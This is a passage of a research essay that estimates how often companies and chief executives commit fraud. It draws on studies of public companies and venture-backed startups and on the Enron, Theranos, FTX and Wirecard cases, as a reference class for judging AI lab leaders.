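The 60% is much higher than the 10% because it counts everyone who ever misstates earnings, while the 10% covers a single year, and because it includes much smaller deceptions, which inflated the share price by only about 2% on average. *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?* uses a different structural model, which infers the amount of manipulation from the relationship between earnings and share prices, and concludes instead that it is modest. Neither model has data on misstatements that nobody found, so both depend heavily on their assumptions about how executives behave.

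In *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Koski and colleagues (2020) trained a statistical model on companies that regulators had penalised for misrepresenting their finances, and used it to estimate that 22.3% of listed companies did the same in an average year. Given one company that was misrepresenting its finances and one that wasn't, the model would rank the first as more suspicious about 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide whom to investigate, but many honest companies could still look suspicious. The 22.3% estimate also covers listed companies of all sizes, while the 10% estimate covers only large ones.

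A model trained on known cases may also flag companies that resemble the penalised ones in being easy to catch, rather than in being dishonest. Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, argue for estimating the two probabilities separately. Dyck and colleagues interpret one earlier model that did so as implying a fraud rate of 10 to 15% among companies that went public between 1995 and 2005.

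Most of these methods indicate that the majority of corporate misconduct is missing from the public record. Their estimates of the rate differ mainly because they count different things, and stricter definitions give lower rates. Dyck and colleagues' estimates range from 41% of large companies for any misreporting beyond clerical errors, to 10% for alleged securities fraud, to 2.5% for severe misreporting of the kind auditors expose. The 10% figure is closest to the ordinary meaning of fraud, though it counts allegations.

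The estimate is also a rate for companies, not for chief executives. SEC accounting cases suggest that, over ten years in the job, about 5.5% of large companies' chief executives become involved in a fraud for which the SEC later names them. If only a third of such frauds come to light, the true share is about 17%, or 12 to 23% across the interval for the detection rate. A second calculation starts from the 4% of companies that begin a fraud each year and assumes that the chief executive is involved in 72% of cases, which gives nearly 30% over ten years. That is probably too high, because the 72% comes from SEC accounting cases, while the 4% also draws on class actions, some of them over price fixing or pollution that the chief executive may have known nothing about. Both calculations assume that chief executives are involved in the same share of hidden frauds as of exposed ones. The share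 may be higher for hidden frauds, since chief executives have the most power to keep a fraud hidden.

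## Fraud in venture-backed startups

The rates so far come from publicly traded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on money from private investors, so startups are another possible reference class. Many startups depend on venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies, hoping that a few big successes will pay for the failures.

The February 2026 version of *Venture Fraud*, by Dyck, Fang and colleagues, collects 614 cases of alleged fraud at American venture-backed startups founded since 2000. The revised version covers 654 startups, but the detailed rates come from the February version. Alexander Dyck also co-wrote the Arthur Andersen study.

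### Where the cases come from

The researchers found 124 cases in SEC releases, 77 in Justice Department releases and 204 in securities class actions. In Westlaw, a legal database, they found 200 other suits that courts had not dismissed and 85 that were dismissed or withdrawn. They also found 17 allegations in news reports. Some cases appear in more than one source.

A case counts only if someone accused the founder or the startup of a material misrepresentation. This definition is narrower than the one behind the 10% estimate for large public companies because it excludes bribery, price fixing, insider trading and personal misconduct. One example is Frank, a startup that JPMorgan agreed to buy for $175 million. Its founder, Charlie Javice, told the bank that Frank had about 4.25 million student users when it had closer to 300,000. In 2025, a court sentenced Javice to more than seven years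 in prison.

In 70% of the SEC cases, the alleged lies were about the startup's finances, and in 24% they were about its product. Investors were victims in 89% of the SEC cases and the government in 4%. The government was a victim in 16% of the criminal cases.

About one case in six is a dismissed suit or a press allegation. Dyck, Fang and colleagues include these because suing is expensive enough to discourage frivolous claims and judges often dismiss suits on procedural grounds. For example, investors who sued the chief executive of the startup Spartan Micro lost in court only because their contract required arbitration. That is a fair reason to keep some dismissed suits, but others surely failed because the accusation was weak. The 512 cases that the researchers call "enforced" aren't all proven either, since they include settlements and suits still in progress.

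### How many startups are caught

Among startups that raised at least $10 million, 1.85% have had an alleged fraud come to light. That figure covers each startup's whole life so far, so it cannot be compared directly with the 1 to 4% of large public companies that have a fraud under way in a given year. The yearly rate for these startups averages 0.48%. Dyck, Fang and colleagues call the rates in the two markets comparable, but they also cite a rate for listed companies that is twice as high, 0.96%, and includes only SEC and Justice Department cases.

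They argue that the true rate at startups is probably at least similar, because fraud at private companies is harder to detect. Each year about 0.14% of startups that had already raised $10 million began a fraud that later came to light. The Andersen study implies that about 4% of large public companies begin a fraud each year, including frauds that are never caught. The definitions differ, but for startups to match that figure, only about one startup fraud in 30 could ever come to light. It is conceivable that obscure companies escape detection that often, but hard to believe that famous ones do.

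Many startup frauds probably stay hidden, partly because startup investors find it harder to sue as a class. Investors in a listed company can do so because courts presume that they all relied on a market price that reflected the false statement. A startup's shares have no such price, so each investor has to prove reliance separately. A judge refused to apply the presumption to Theranos, the blood-testing startup, for this reason. Fewer than 3% of the class actions in the database that Dyck, Fang and colleagues used were against private companies.

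Investors also have reasons not to sue. According to The D&O Diary's *Unicorn Companies and Securities Litigation* (2024), the law professor Verity Winship found that shareholder suits are rare at "unicorns", private startups worth at least $1 billion. *Unicorn Shareholder Suits* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) offers one explanation, which is that venture funds need a good reputation among founders. When the fund Benchmark sued Uber before the company went public, one headline read "What Was Benchmark Thinking?"

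Even the suits that investors do file are hard to find. UC Law SF's *Startup Litigation Digest*, a newsletter on such disputes, describes them as often hidden on obscure court dockets without a published opinion. When Dyck, Fang and colleagues checked their data against the digest, they found they had captured 19 of 24 eligible cases. They probably missed a larger share of the cases too obscure to appear in the digest.

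The yearly rate for startups that raised at least $10 million rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Greater attention from regulators is an unlikely explanation, since the rate fell over the same period at companies owned by private equity funds, which are also private and have similarly sophisticated investors. But startup investors may have become more willing to sue. Dyck suggested this in the news article *The End of Faking It in Silicon Valley*: "There is more money at stake, so it just changes the calculus."

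Some of the sixfold rise could also come from the growth of the companies in the sample. The sample contains only startups founded since 2000, so none was more than about three years old in 2003, but many were large and mature by 2021. Larger startups have higher rates of detected fraud.

### A comparison at the stock market listing

Dyck, Fang and colleagues compared venture-backed companies with others under equal scrutiny by studying 4,094 companies that had just gone public. All public companies must meet the same disclosure rules, and they attract the same class-action lawyers. A fraud that comes to light soon after listing probably reflects how the company was run while it was private.

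Investors filed class actions against 8.6% of the venture-backed companies and 3.4% of the rest over alleged deception that began within two years of the listing. These figures leave out suits that judges dismissed. Part of the gap was due to differences in industry, size and growth. After adjusting for these, the gap was 4.4 percentage points among the 1,707 companies with enough financial data.

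The average rate of suits among these 1,707 companies was 8.1%, and the 4.4-percentage-point gap between venture-backed companies and the others is 54% of that average. Summaries often misreport this as venture-backed companies being "54% more likely" to face a suit. If 39% of the 1,707 had venture backing, as in the full sample, the adjusted rates would be about 10.8% for venture-backed companies and 6.4% for the others, which makes venture-backed companies about 70% more likely to face a suit.

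This gap was 4.5 points for companies that listed in 2002–2012 and 4.3 points for those that listed in 2013–2023. These numbers don't support the researchers' claim that the recent decade mainly accounts for the gap, a claim that would fit their view that investors have become too lenient. Only the later gap is statistically significant, because the earlier period has fewer companies.

One check was supposed to include only settlements of at least $3 million, but its numbers are identical to those in the main analysis, presumably by mistake, so it can't show whether the gap holds for serious cases. The comparison also does not adjust for share price volatility. If venture-backed companies have more volatile shares, they would have more of the sharp price falls that prompt suits, even if they were as honest as other companies.

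### What predicts fraud

Dyck, Fang and colleagues then followed 78,852 venture-backed startups year by year from their founding to see which features made a fraud more likely to start in a given year. They dropped a startup from the data once its alleged fraud began, or when it closed, went public or was acquired.

One was a founder-controlled board, on which founders and other executives hold more than half the seats, or exactly half when investors hold fewer. The board can dismiss the chief executive and must approve major decisions, while investors without board control can usually only veto certain actions. A 2023 lawsuit accused Ryan Breslow, founder of the payments company Bolt, of borrowing $30 million against company assets, failing to repay it and removing directors who tried to protect the company. The parties settled in 2024 on terms that included repayment.

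Founder control has become more common. In 2003 venture investors controlled 60% of startup boards after the second round of funding, and by 2013 they controlled 25%. The researchers link this to abundant capital, which lets founders choose among investors and demand better terms.

Fraud was also more common at startups with more investors. Each additional investor was associated with an increase in the chance of fraud equal to 8.4% of the average rate. An investor with a small stake gains little from checking the accounts and may assume that someone else has done so. The mix of investors also mattered, since mutual funds, hedge funds and other investors outside traditional venture capital tend to monitor founders less closely.

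Convex payoffs, which rise steeply with great success and fall little with failure, also predicted fraud. Suppose investors pay $50 million for half of a startup, and the deal gives them either the first $100 million from any sale or half the price, whichever is more. If the company sells for $80 million, its founders get nothing. If it sells for $300 million, they get $150 million. A founder who expects an $80 million sale loses no money if a lie fails and could become very rich if it works. Terms that guarantee investors more than their money back predicted more fraud, but they covered only about 3% of funding rounds by value, so they can't explain most cases.

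Startups were also more likely to commit fraud later if they raised their first funding round when money was plentiful. In such markets, investors compete for founders, which can lead to quicker vetting and weaker contracts. Dyck, Fang and colleagues measured market conditions by how highly investors valued early-stage startups in the same sector and year. An increase in those valuations of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with a 27% higher rate of later fraud. Davis reports in *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why* that, in the revised study, startups that launched in overheated markets were 19% more likely to commit fraud.

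To test whether hot markets cause fraud, the researchers used recent flows of money into buyout funds, which purchase established companies. These flows tend to rise and fall with venture capital but should have no direct effect on whether a startup founder lies. The estimated effect was much larger with this method, at 139%. But buyout money also follows general optimism about a sector, and optimism could tempt founders to lie even if investors checked them carefully. The researchers also describe startup valuations as following the fraud rate by two to three years, while their explanation requires valuations to come first. This may only be a wording error.

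### Founder control at larger startups

The main finding is that startups with founder-controlled boards are 88% more likely to commit fraud. That is about six extra frauds a year per 10,000 startups, compared with an average of about seven. The effect looks different in other samples.

| Startups or cases included | Average frauds started per 10,000 startups a year | Extra frauds with a founder-controlled board | Extra as a share of the average |
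|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 5.9 | 88% |
| Raised at least $1 million | 8.2 | 6.1 | 74% |
| Raised at least $5 million | 11.1 | 7.0 | 63% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 13.7 | 7.1 | 52% |
| Without dismissed suits and press allegations | 5.7 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Without cryptocurrency startups | 5.3 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Without class actions | 5.1 | 2.4 | 47% |

The relative effect shrinks as startups get larger, because the average rises faster than the number of extra frauds. For startups that raised at least $10 million, the number of extra frauds is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12. Excluding class actions leaves only startups that never listed, and the effect among them is only weakly significant.

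A base rate for startups already includes many with founder-controlled boards, which made up half of the yearly observations for which the researchers had board data. If half of the startups that raised $10 million have such boards, the rates in the table work out at about 17 frauds per 10,000 startups a year with founder control and 10 without. Learning that founders control the board should therefore raise the estimate by about a quarter, from the average of 13.7 to about 17, rather than by 88%.

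Founder control may also be a sign of fraud risk rather than a cause of it. A founder who plans to deceive investors has a strong motive to insist on a friendly board. Dyck, Fang and colleagues partly address this by comparing the same startup in different years, and they still find the effect. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between founders, but a founder may still have taken control of the board because trouble had already begun.

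Board information is missing for 72% of the yearly observations. The researchers take the higher coefficients for startups with missing data as evidence that secrecy encourages fraud, but this misreads their regression. They entered each missing valuation as zero on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to $1 million, so the coefficient compares these startups with companies of that size. Startups with no recorded valuation look fairly ordinary, since they had about the same fraud rate as otherwise similar ones worth $9.5 million, and the average recorded valuation was $23 million.

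Valuation predicted fraud more strongly than board control did. A doubling of valuation was associated with about 13 more frauds per 10,000 startups a year, though some of that must reflect the attention that valuable companies attract. Applying this pattern to the leading AI labs would extend it far beyond the data. The highest size cut-off in the analysis is only $10 million raised, and Bolt, one of the larger companies in the study, was worth $11 billion at its peak. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026.

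### Founders' traits and later careers

Dyck, Fang and colleagues conclude that governance matters much more than who the founders are. Board control, investor ownership, payoff terms and the number and type of investors together had 5.6 times the explanatory power of five founder traits. But the governance factors explained only 0.016% of the variation in when and where frauds began, and the founder traits 0.003%. Such small figures are normal for an event this rare, but they still mean that nobody could pick out the dishonest startups from either set of facts.

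The five traits were the founder's age, gender, earlier startup experience, education at a top university, and whether the founder worked alone. None of them measures honesty, so a record of deceiving colleagues could still be a strong warning about a particular chief executive.

Accusations of fraud did not seem to end founders' careers. The researchers matched each accused founder with a similar one who had never been accused, and counted the new venture-backed companies each started over the next six years. The accused founders started 0.017 more on average, effectively no difference. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large drop in the number of companies founded. It doesn't show whether accused founders had to accept less money or stricter terms, and it doesn't separate convicted founders from those whose accusers lost.

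Lyu and Shen found that venture funds that had backed a fraudulent startup invested less afterwards and screened new companies more carefully, and that the funds' own investors gave them less money. Other funds seem to have been willing to back the founders.

### Lawsuits against the investors

Epstein reports that about 25% of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. *A Fresh Look at VC Litigation* (Cable and Strauss, 2026) uses a dataset built from court dockets to challenge the common belief that such suits are rare.

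This figure is much higher than the 1.85% for startups partly because a fund owns shares in many companies. If a fund has 30 investments and each has a 1% chance of leading to a suit that involves the fund, the chance of at least one suit is 26%. The suits also cover many kinds of dispute besides fraud.

Plaintiffs often sue a fund because the startup has no money left. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) gives the example of a former Teespring employee who had won a judgment against the startup but could not collect it. In 2023 the employee also sued Hydrazine Capital, a venture fund affiliated with Sam Altman, alleging that a sale of Teespring's assets had benited its investors and left the company insolvent. A count of lawsuits connected to AI lab leaders would include this one, although it is very weak evidence about Altman's honesty.

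### Cases at AI startups

The clearest AI case is Joonko. Its founder and former chief executive, Ilit Raz, pleaded guilty to securities fraud after raising about $27 million with false claims about the company's customers and revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud*. Her plea establishes intent, which remains unresolved in most of the cases in the fraud statistics.

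Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, allegedly raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI powered the app when contract workers did much of the work by hand, according to What Startup's *VC-backed startups commit more fraud*. Investors would care about the difference even if customers received their purchases on time, because software, unlike human workers, can serve more customers at little extra cost.

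Roy Lee, the chief executive of the AI startup Cluely, admitted that a reported annual revenue figure of $7 million was false, according to Epstein. An admitted public lie is strong evidence of dishonesty, whether or not it legally counts as securities fraud.

Founders who lie about a product usually have to keep the lie going. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) draws on court records of founders prosecuted between 2000 and 2023 to describe how they build a false front, present it to their audience and protect it from exposure. Weiss told Davis that the current AI boom creates the conditions that tempt founders into fraud.

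The founders of Joonko and Nate allegedly made their companies look more advanced or successful than they were. An AI lab's leader might instead have a motive to play down what a model can do when dealing with a safety regulator.

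## Enron, Theranos, FTX and Wirecard compared

Individual cases are better evidence than fraud rates of how a chief executive gets a false claim past directors, auditors and officials. Investigators have documented four in unusual detail: Enron, the blood-testing startup Theranos, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the German payments company Wirecard.

### Enron

Enron reported profits it had not earned and kept debts off its balance sheet. After the scandal broke, its board set up an investigative committee under William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school. In its 2002 report, the committee traced the trouble to 1997, when Enron left an investment partnership out of its accounts. The accounting rules did not allow this, because outsiders had put too little of their own money at risk in the partnership.

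Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, later set up and ran partnerships that did business with Enron. Some of the deals appeared to insure Enron against losses on its investments. But the entities that provided the insurance relied largely on Enron's own shares, so they could not pay if those shares fell along with the investments. The Powers committee found that these deals had raised reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters, and that Fastow had made more than $30 million from the partnerships.

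Enron's directors knew about Fastow's conflict of interest because they had waived the company's code of conduct to let him run the partnerships. They relied on other managers to check that the deals were fair. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, was an accounting scholar and a former dean of Stanford's business school.

Short sellers and the Fortune journalist Bethany McLean were questioning Enron's profits by early 2001. That August, Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". The Wall Street Journal reported on Fastow's partnerships in October, about four years after the first breach, and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. In 2006 a jury convicted Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, who had been chief executive for six months of 2001. Lay died before sentencing, so a judge vacated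 his conviction. Skilling served about 12 years.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and promised a small machine that could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. In a 2018 complaint, the SEC alleged that the company had raised more than $700 million through false claims by Holmes and its president, Ramesh Balwani. The machine ran only about 12 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered, and the company did the rest on other manufacturers' equipment. Theranos told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was little more than $100,000. Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations.

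The deception began well before the years the SEC's case focuses on. In 2010, Theranos sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens a report that praised Theranos's technology and carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer, which had not written it. Holmes admitted at her later criminal trial that she had added the logo.

Two young laboratory employees at Theranos, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, raised concerns inside the company and then left. Both became sources for John Carreyrou, whose first article on Theranos appeared in The Wall Street Journal in October 2015, about five years after the doctored report. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors concluded that one of the company's labs put patients in immediate jeopardy.

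In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Patients were still harmed, according to Dyck, Fang and colleagues, who list misdiagnoses and delayed treatments among the consequences. Holmes was sentenced to just over 11 years, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reports that she was seeking a commutation in January 2026, with almost six years left to serve. She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026). Some headlines called this move a release, but as of early December 2026 she is still in prison.

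### FTX

FTX promised its customers that their deposits would be safe, but Sam Bankman-Fried, its founder and chief executive, let billions of dollars of their money flow to Alameda, a trading firm he also controlled. According to the SEC's complaint of December 2022, this began when the exchange opened in May 2019. Customers sent deposits to bank accounts in Alameda's name, and FTX's software exempted Alameda from the rule that automatically closed other traders' losing positions. Alameda could therefore borrow customers' money almost without limit and without their knowledge. FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors without telling them about this.

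On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which consisted largely of a digital token that FTX had created. The rival exchange Binance then announced that it would sell its holding of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, three and a half years after it opened.

John Ray, who had overseen Enron's liquidation, took over as chief executive of FTX. In a declaration to the bankruptcy court, he described "a complete failure of corporate controls" worse than any in his career. FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts, and many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

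A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The defence had wanted to show that the investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges replied that the customers were defrauded as soon as their money went to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed it could be returned. The *Kousisis* ruling on the painting contractor follows the same principle.

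Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the week of that decision, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion, as Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports.

### Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments and in 2018 joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, and the proceeds supposedly sat in trust accounts. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of this money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage from the collapse at about €24 billion.

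Prosecutors say the false accounts began in 2015. They allege that Wirecard's real business was losing money, and that its managers invented revenue to make the company look successful and keep banks and bond investors lending. If that date is right, the scheme lasted about five years, roughly twice the average in the second COSO study.

Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began raising questions about Wirecard in 2015. In 2018, employees told Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, about suspected forgeries. Gill brought in outside lawyers, but Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, took control of the inquiry and Wirecard forced Gill out. Documents from Gill supported a series of Financial Times articles in 2019. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against McCrum and another journalist.

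Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has not been convicted. He has been in pre-trial custody for more than six years, according to n-tv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the trial began in December 2022 and has taken more than 300 days in court, and that the judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027. In early December 2026, prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted for Braun and two co-defendants, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

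Braun's defence is that Marsalek, who fled in 2020, deceived him too, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the judges called this account baseless in September, so a conviction seems likely. Until then, Wirecard illustrates the difference between fraud at a company and fraud by its chief executive, because the money was missing whether or not Braun knew.

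### What the companies had in common

| | Enron | Theranos | FTX | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Mostly outsiders, with financial expertise | Famous former officials, few with medical training | Hardly functioned | Had no audit committee until 2019 |
| Auditor | Arthur Andersen, which also sold Enron consulting | Investors saw no recent audited accounts | Two small firms | EY, for about ten years |
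| Main decision-makers | Lay, Skilling and Fastow | Holmes and Balwani | Bankman-Fried and a few friends | Braun and Marsalek |
| Treatment of critics | Pressure on sceptical analysts | Legal threats and private detectives | Settlements with people who complained | Legal threats and surveillance |
| Prominent supporters | Senior politicians | Henry Kissinger, George Shultz | Sports stars, recipients of political donations | Angela Merkel |
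| Regulators | The SEC had not fully reviewed its annual reports for years | Had cleared only one of its tests by October 2015 | Mostly offshore | BaFin took action against critics |

The boards had little in common. Enron's directors understood finance, but their expertise did not prevent fraud. Most of Theranos's directors had built their careers in diplomacy, the armed forces or Congress, and FTX hardly had a board.

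The directors of Enron, Theranos and Wirecard all depended on management for information. A Theranos director could have asked to watch the machine produce a result from a blood sample that Holmes had not chosen. Enron's directors could have asked who would bear the loss if Enron's shares fell. These checks required some curiosity and access to the right employees more than specialist knowledge.

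The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had for more than three years not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for the company. EY relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. An auditor of an AI lab's safety claims would be in much the same position if the lab chose which test results to hand over.

Authority was most concentrated at Theranos, where Holmes had almost all the votes, and at FTX, where Bankman-Fried owned most of the company. Braun was Wirecard's largest shareholder but had only about 7% of its shares, and Enron's leaders had far less than a controlling stake. So a large fraud does not require secure founder control. At all four companies, however, a very small group controlled the information that would have exposed the fraud.

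The four companies hid their frauds in different ways. Enron disclosed some of Fastow's deals in footnotes that few readers could follow. Theranos refused to explain its technology, saying it was a trade secret. At FTX, Bankman-Fried had colleagues use auto-deleting messages. Wirecard's suspicious revenue came through distant companies that outsiders found hard to inspect. An AI lab could most easily use trade secrecy as an excuse, because labs often have real secrets to protect.

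Prominent supporters made all four companies look safer than they were. Chancellor Merkel brought up Wirecard's plans on a visit to China in September 2019, months after the Financial Times had reported allegations of forgery. Such supporters rarely check the facts themselves, and each new one may assume that an earlier one has.

The four cases differ most in how regulators behaved. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, treated Wirecard as a technology company and directly supervised only its banking subsidiary. The German parliament's committee of inquiry, which reported in 2021, criticised BaFin, EY and Wirecard's own supervisory board. Officials were also reluctant to believe that a rare German technology success was fraudulent. Governments that regard an AI lab as a national asset could easily make the same mistake.

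### Why shared traits can mislead

A trait is evidence of fraud only if it is more common among fraudulent companies than among honest ones. The table contains no honest companies, so it does not work as a checklist for scoring AI labs.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 fast-growing firms are frauds, and that all of the frauds have a powerful founder and a famous board, but so do 60% of the honest firms. The likelihood ratio is then 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. All 10 frauds and 54 of the 90 honest firms have both features, so a firm with both has a 10 in 64 chance of being a fraud, or about 16%. Knowing that a firm has them raises the estimate from 10% to 16%, which is much less than their presence in all four companies might suggest.

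Even that is generous, because four cases cannot establish that every fraud has the trait. If only 47% of frauds had it, there would still be about a 5% chance that four frauds picked at random all had it. The trait would then be less common among frauds than among honest firms, so finding it in a company would be weak evidence against fraud.

Adding more traits doesn't solve the problem, because the traits mostly come from the founder's control of the company. A founder with firm control can also choose friendly directors, limit what they see and drive out critics, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for these traits counts the same evidence several times. Five traits with a ratio of 1.7 each would raise a 10% prior to about 60% only if they were independent.

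A trait found in only some frauds can be a better warning than one found in all of them, if honest firms rarely have it. Suppose that half of all fraudulent firms set private detectives on former employees, and that 5% of honest firms do. The practice is then ten times as common among fraudulent firms, so discovering it would raise a 10% probability of fraud to about 53%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. I expect retaliation against critics to be more informative than a charismatic founder or a famous board, since honest companies have much less reason to retaliate.

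Studies that compare fraudulent companies with honest ones are better evidence than famous cases. They usually find modest links between a company's traits and fraud, as with changes of auditor in the second COSO study and founder-controlled boards in the startup data.

The four companies are famous partly because they collapsed. A founder who lies about a product and then manages to build it may never be investigated. The conditions these companies shared could therefore have caused failure or exposure rather than fraud. The cases can still show how people hide a deception, but they are a poor guide to how often deception happens.

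### Who exposes fraud

Journalists played a large part in exposing all four companies, which is unusual. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that someone outside management revealed, employees accounted for 17%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

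Selection also partly explains why journalists played a larger role in the four famous cases. A reporter can build a career on exposing a famous company but gains little from exposing an obscure one, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that this incentive mattered mainly in large cases. That is mildly encouraging for AI labs, which get a lot of press attention. But journalists usually need a source inside the company, as Carreyrou and McCrum did.

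Employees have good reasons not to report fraud. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their job changed significantly. Soon after Watkins warned Lay, Enron sought legal advice on the risks of dismissing her. Theranos accused Tyler Shultz of revealing its secrets, even though his grandfather, George Shultz, sat on its board, and Tyler's family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

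Money can also encourage people to report fraud. American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over a fraud against it and keep part of what the government recovers. Such suits are especially useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the health care frauds in the study but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards matter, though health care workers may also find fraud easier to recognise.

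Employers can also pay for silence. The examiner in the FTX bankruptcy reported in 2024 that the group had paid more than $25 million to settle with seven people who had raised complaints. Owning shares may also discourage employees from exposing a fraud, since those whose savings depend on the share price would lose money. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies accused of misreporting had granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the years of the alleged misreporting, and that those which granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

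Fear and money explain only part of the silence. Janine Crivelli and three other management researchers followed Theranos over 15 years through court testimony, internal emails, private messages and interviews. According to the University of St.Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* (2026), they found that employees rarely made a single clear decision to support or reject the fraud. Many believed in the technology or its social purpose, and at first took irregularities for temporary compromises or the normal setbacks of building something new. Colleagues reinforced these explanations, and some employees came to doubt their own judgement instead of the company.

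Theranos employees' doubts grew as technical failures, secrecy and harm to customers accumulated. Intimidation kept them quiet for a while, but also weakened their trust in Holmes. Some eventually preserved evidence, resigned or reported what they knew. Whistleblowers often took a long time to come forward, so a lack of complaints at a young company is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

This study covers one notorious fraud and has the same selection problem as the table. Employees at honest startups also work long hours for a mission and tolerate prototypes that keep failing. People who testify after a scandal may also remember their doubts as starting earlier than they did. The study is more convincing on how employees explain away a fraud than on how to recognise one from outside.

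The researchers recommend that boards and investors get independent access to employees and technical evidence, and that staff be able to report concerns without going through the founder or the founder's allies. Gill's experience at Wirecard shows why staff need such a route, since the inquiry passed to one of the executives it should have examined. California's SB 53 protects some AI lab employees who report catastrophic risks but does not offer them the kind of reward that seems to have worked in health care.

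## Statistical studies of growth pressure and stock pay

Enron, Theranos, FTX and Wirecard all promised rapid growth, but so do many honest companies. Economists have compared thousands of companies to find out whether pressure to keep growing or being paid in shares makes executives more likely to cheat. They disagree mainly about the effect of stock pay.

### Targets that nobody can meet

In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), the Harvard economist Michael Jensen argues that overvalued shares can push managers into fraud. He calls shares overvalued when their price exceeds the company's underlying value, and worries about gaps of 100% or more. By definition, managers of an overvalued company cannot deliver the results that would justify its share price, except by luck.

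Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion and want a return of 10% a year. The company makes $1 billion a year in profit and pays no dividends, so it has to be worth $259 billion in ten years. If investors then pay 20 times annual profit for its shares, it will need a profit of about $13 billion, which requires growth of 29% a year. If the best its managers can honestly achieve is 20%, profit will reach only $6.2 billion, and the company is worth about $48 billion today, less than half its price.

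After one year, investors expect a profit of $1.29 billion, but the company earns $1.20 billion. Managers can cover the $90 million gap by booking some of next year's sales early. Those sales are then missing from the second year, which widens that year's gap from $230 million to $320 million.

Managers' first steps are often legal. In a survey that Jensen cites, 80% of 401 finance chiefs said their companies might cut spending on things like research or advertising to meet an earnings target, and almost 40% said they might book revenue sooner if accounting rules allowed it. Jensen says managers then turn to acquisitions and risky projects that look like growth, and some eventually turn to fraud. A chief executive who asks the board to help bring the share price down is likely to lose the job. In a 2004 draft, Jensen adds that paying managers in shares makes the problem worse, and that takeovers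 can't solve it because nobody can make money by buying an overvalued company and correcting its price.

This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe a company's underlying value. Jensen put Enron's at about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, but his figure is a guess. He also treats accounting fraud as proof that managers knew their shares were overvalued, although managers also falsify accounts to hide a failed investment or collect a bonus. Enron fits the theory imperfectly, since its first known breach came in 1997, about three years before its share price peaked.

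There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that companies performing below their aspirations are more likely to misrepresent their finances. Harris and Bromiley (2007) found this in *Incentives to Cheat*, a study of restatements prompted by accounting irregularities. A missed target can create pressure even at a company whose share price is reasonable.

### Studies that link stock pay to misreporting

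Companies give executives shares and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) so that executives gain when shareholders do. But executives can also gain when false information raises the share price, if they sell before the truth comes out.

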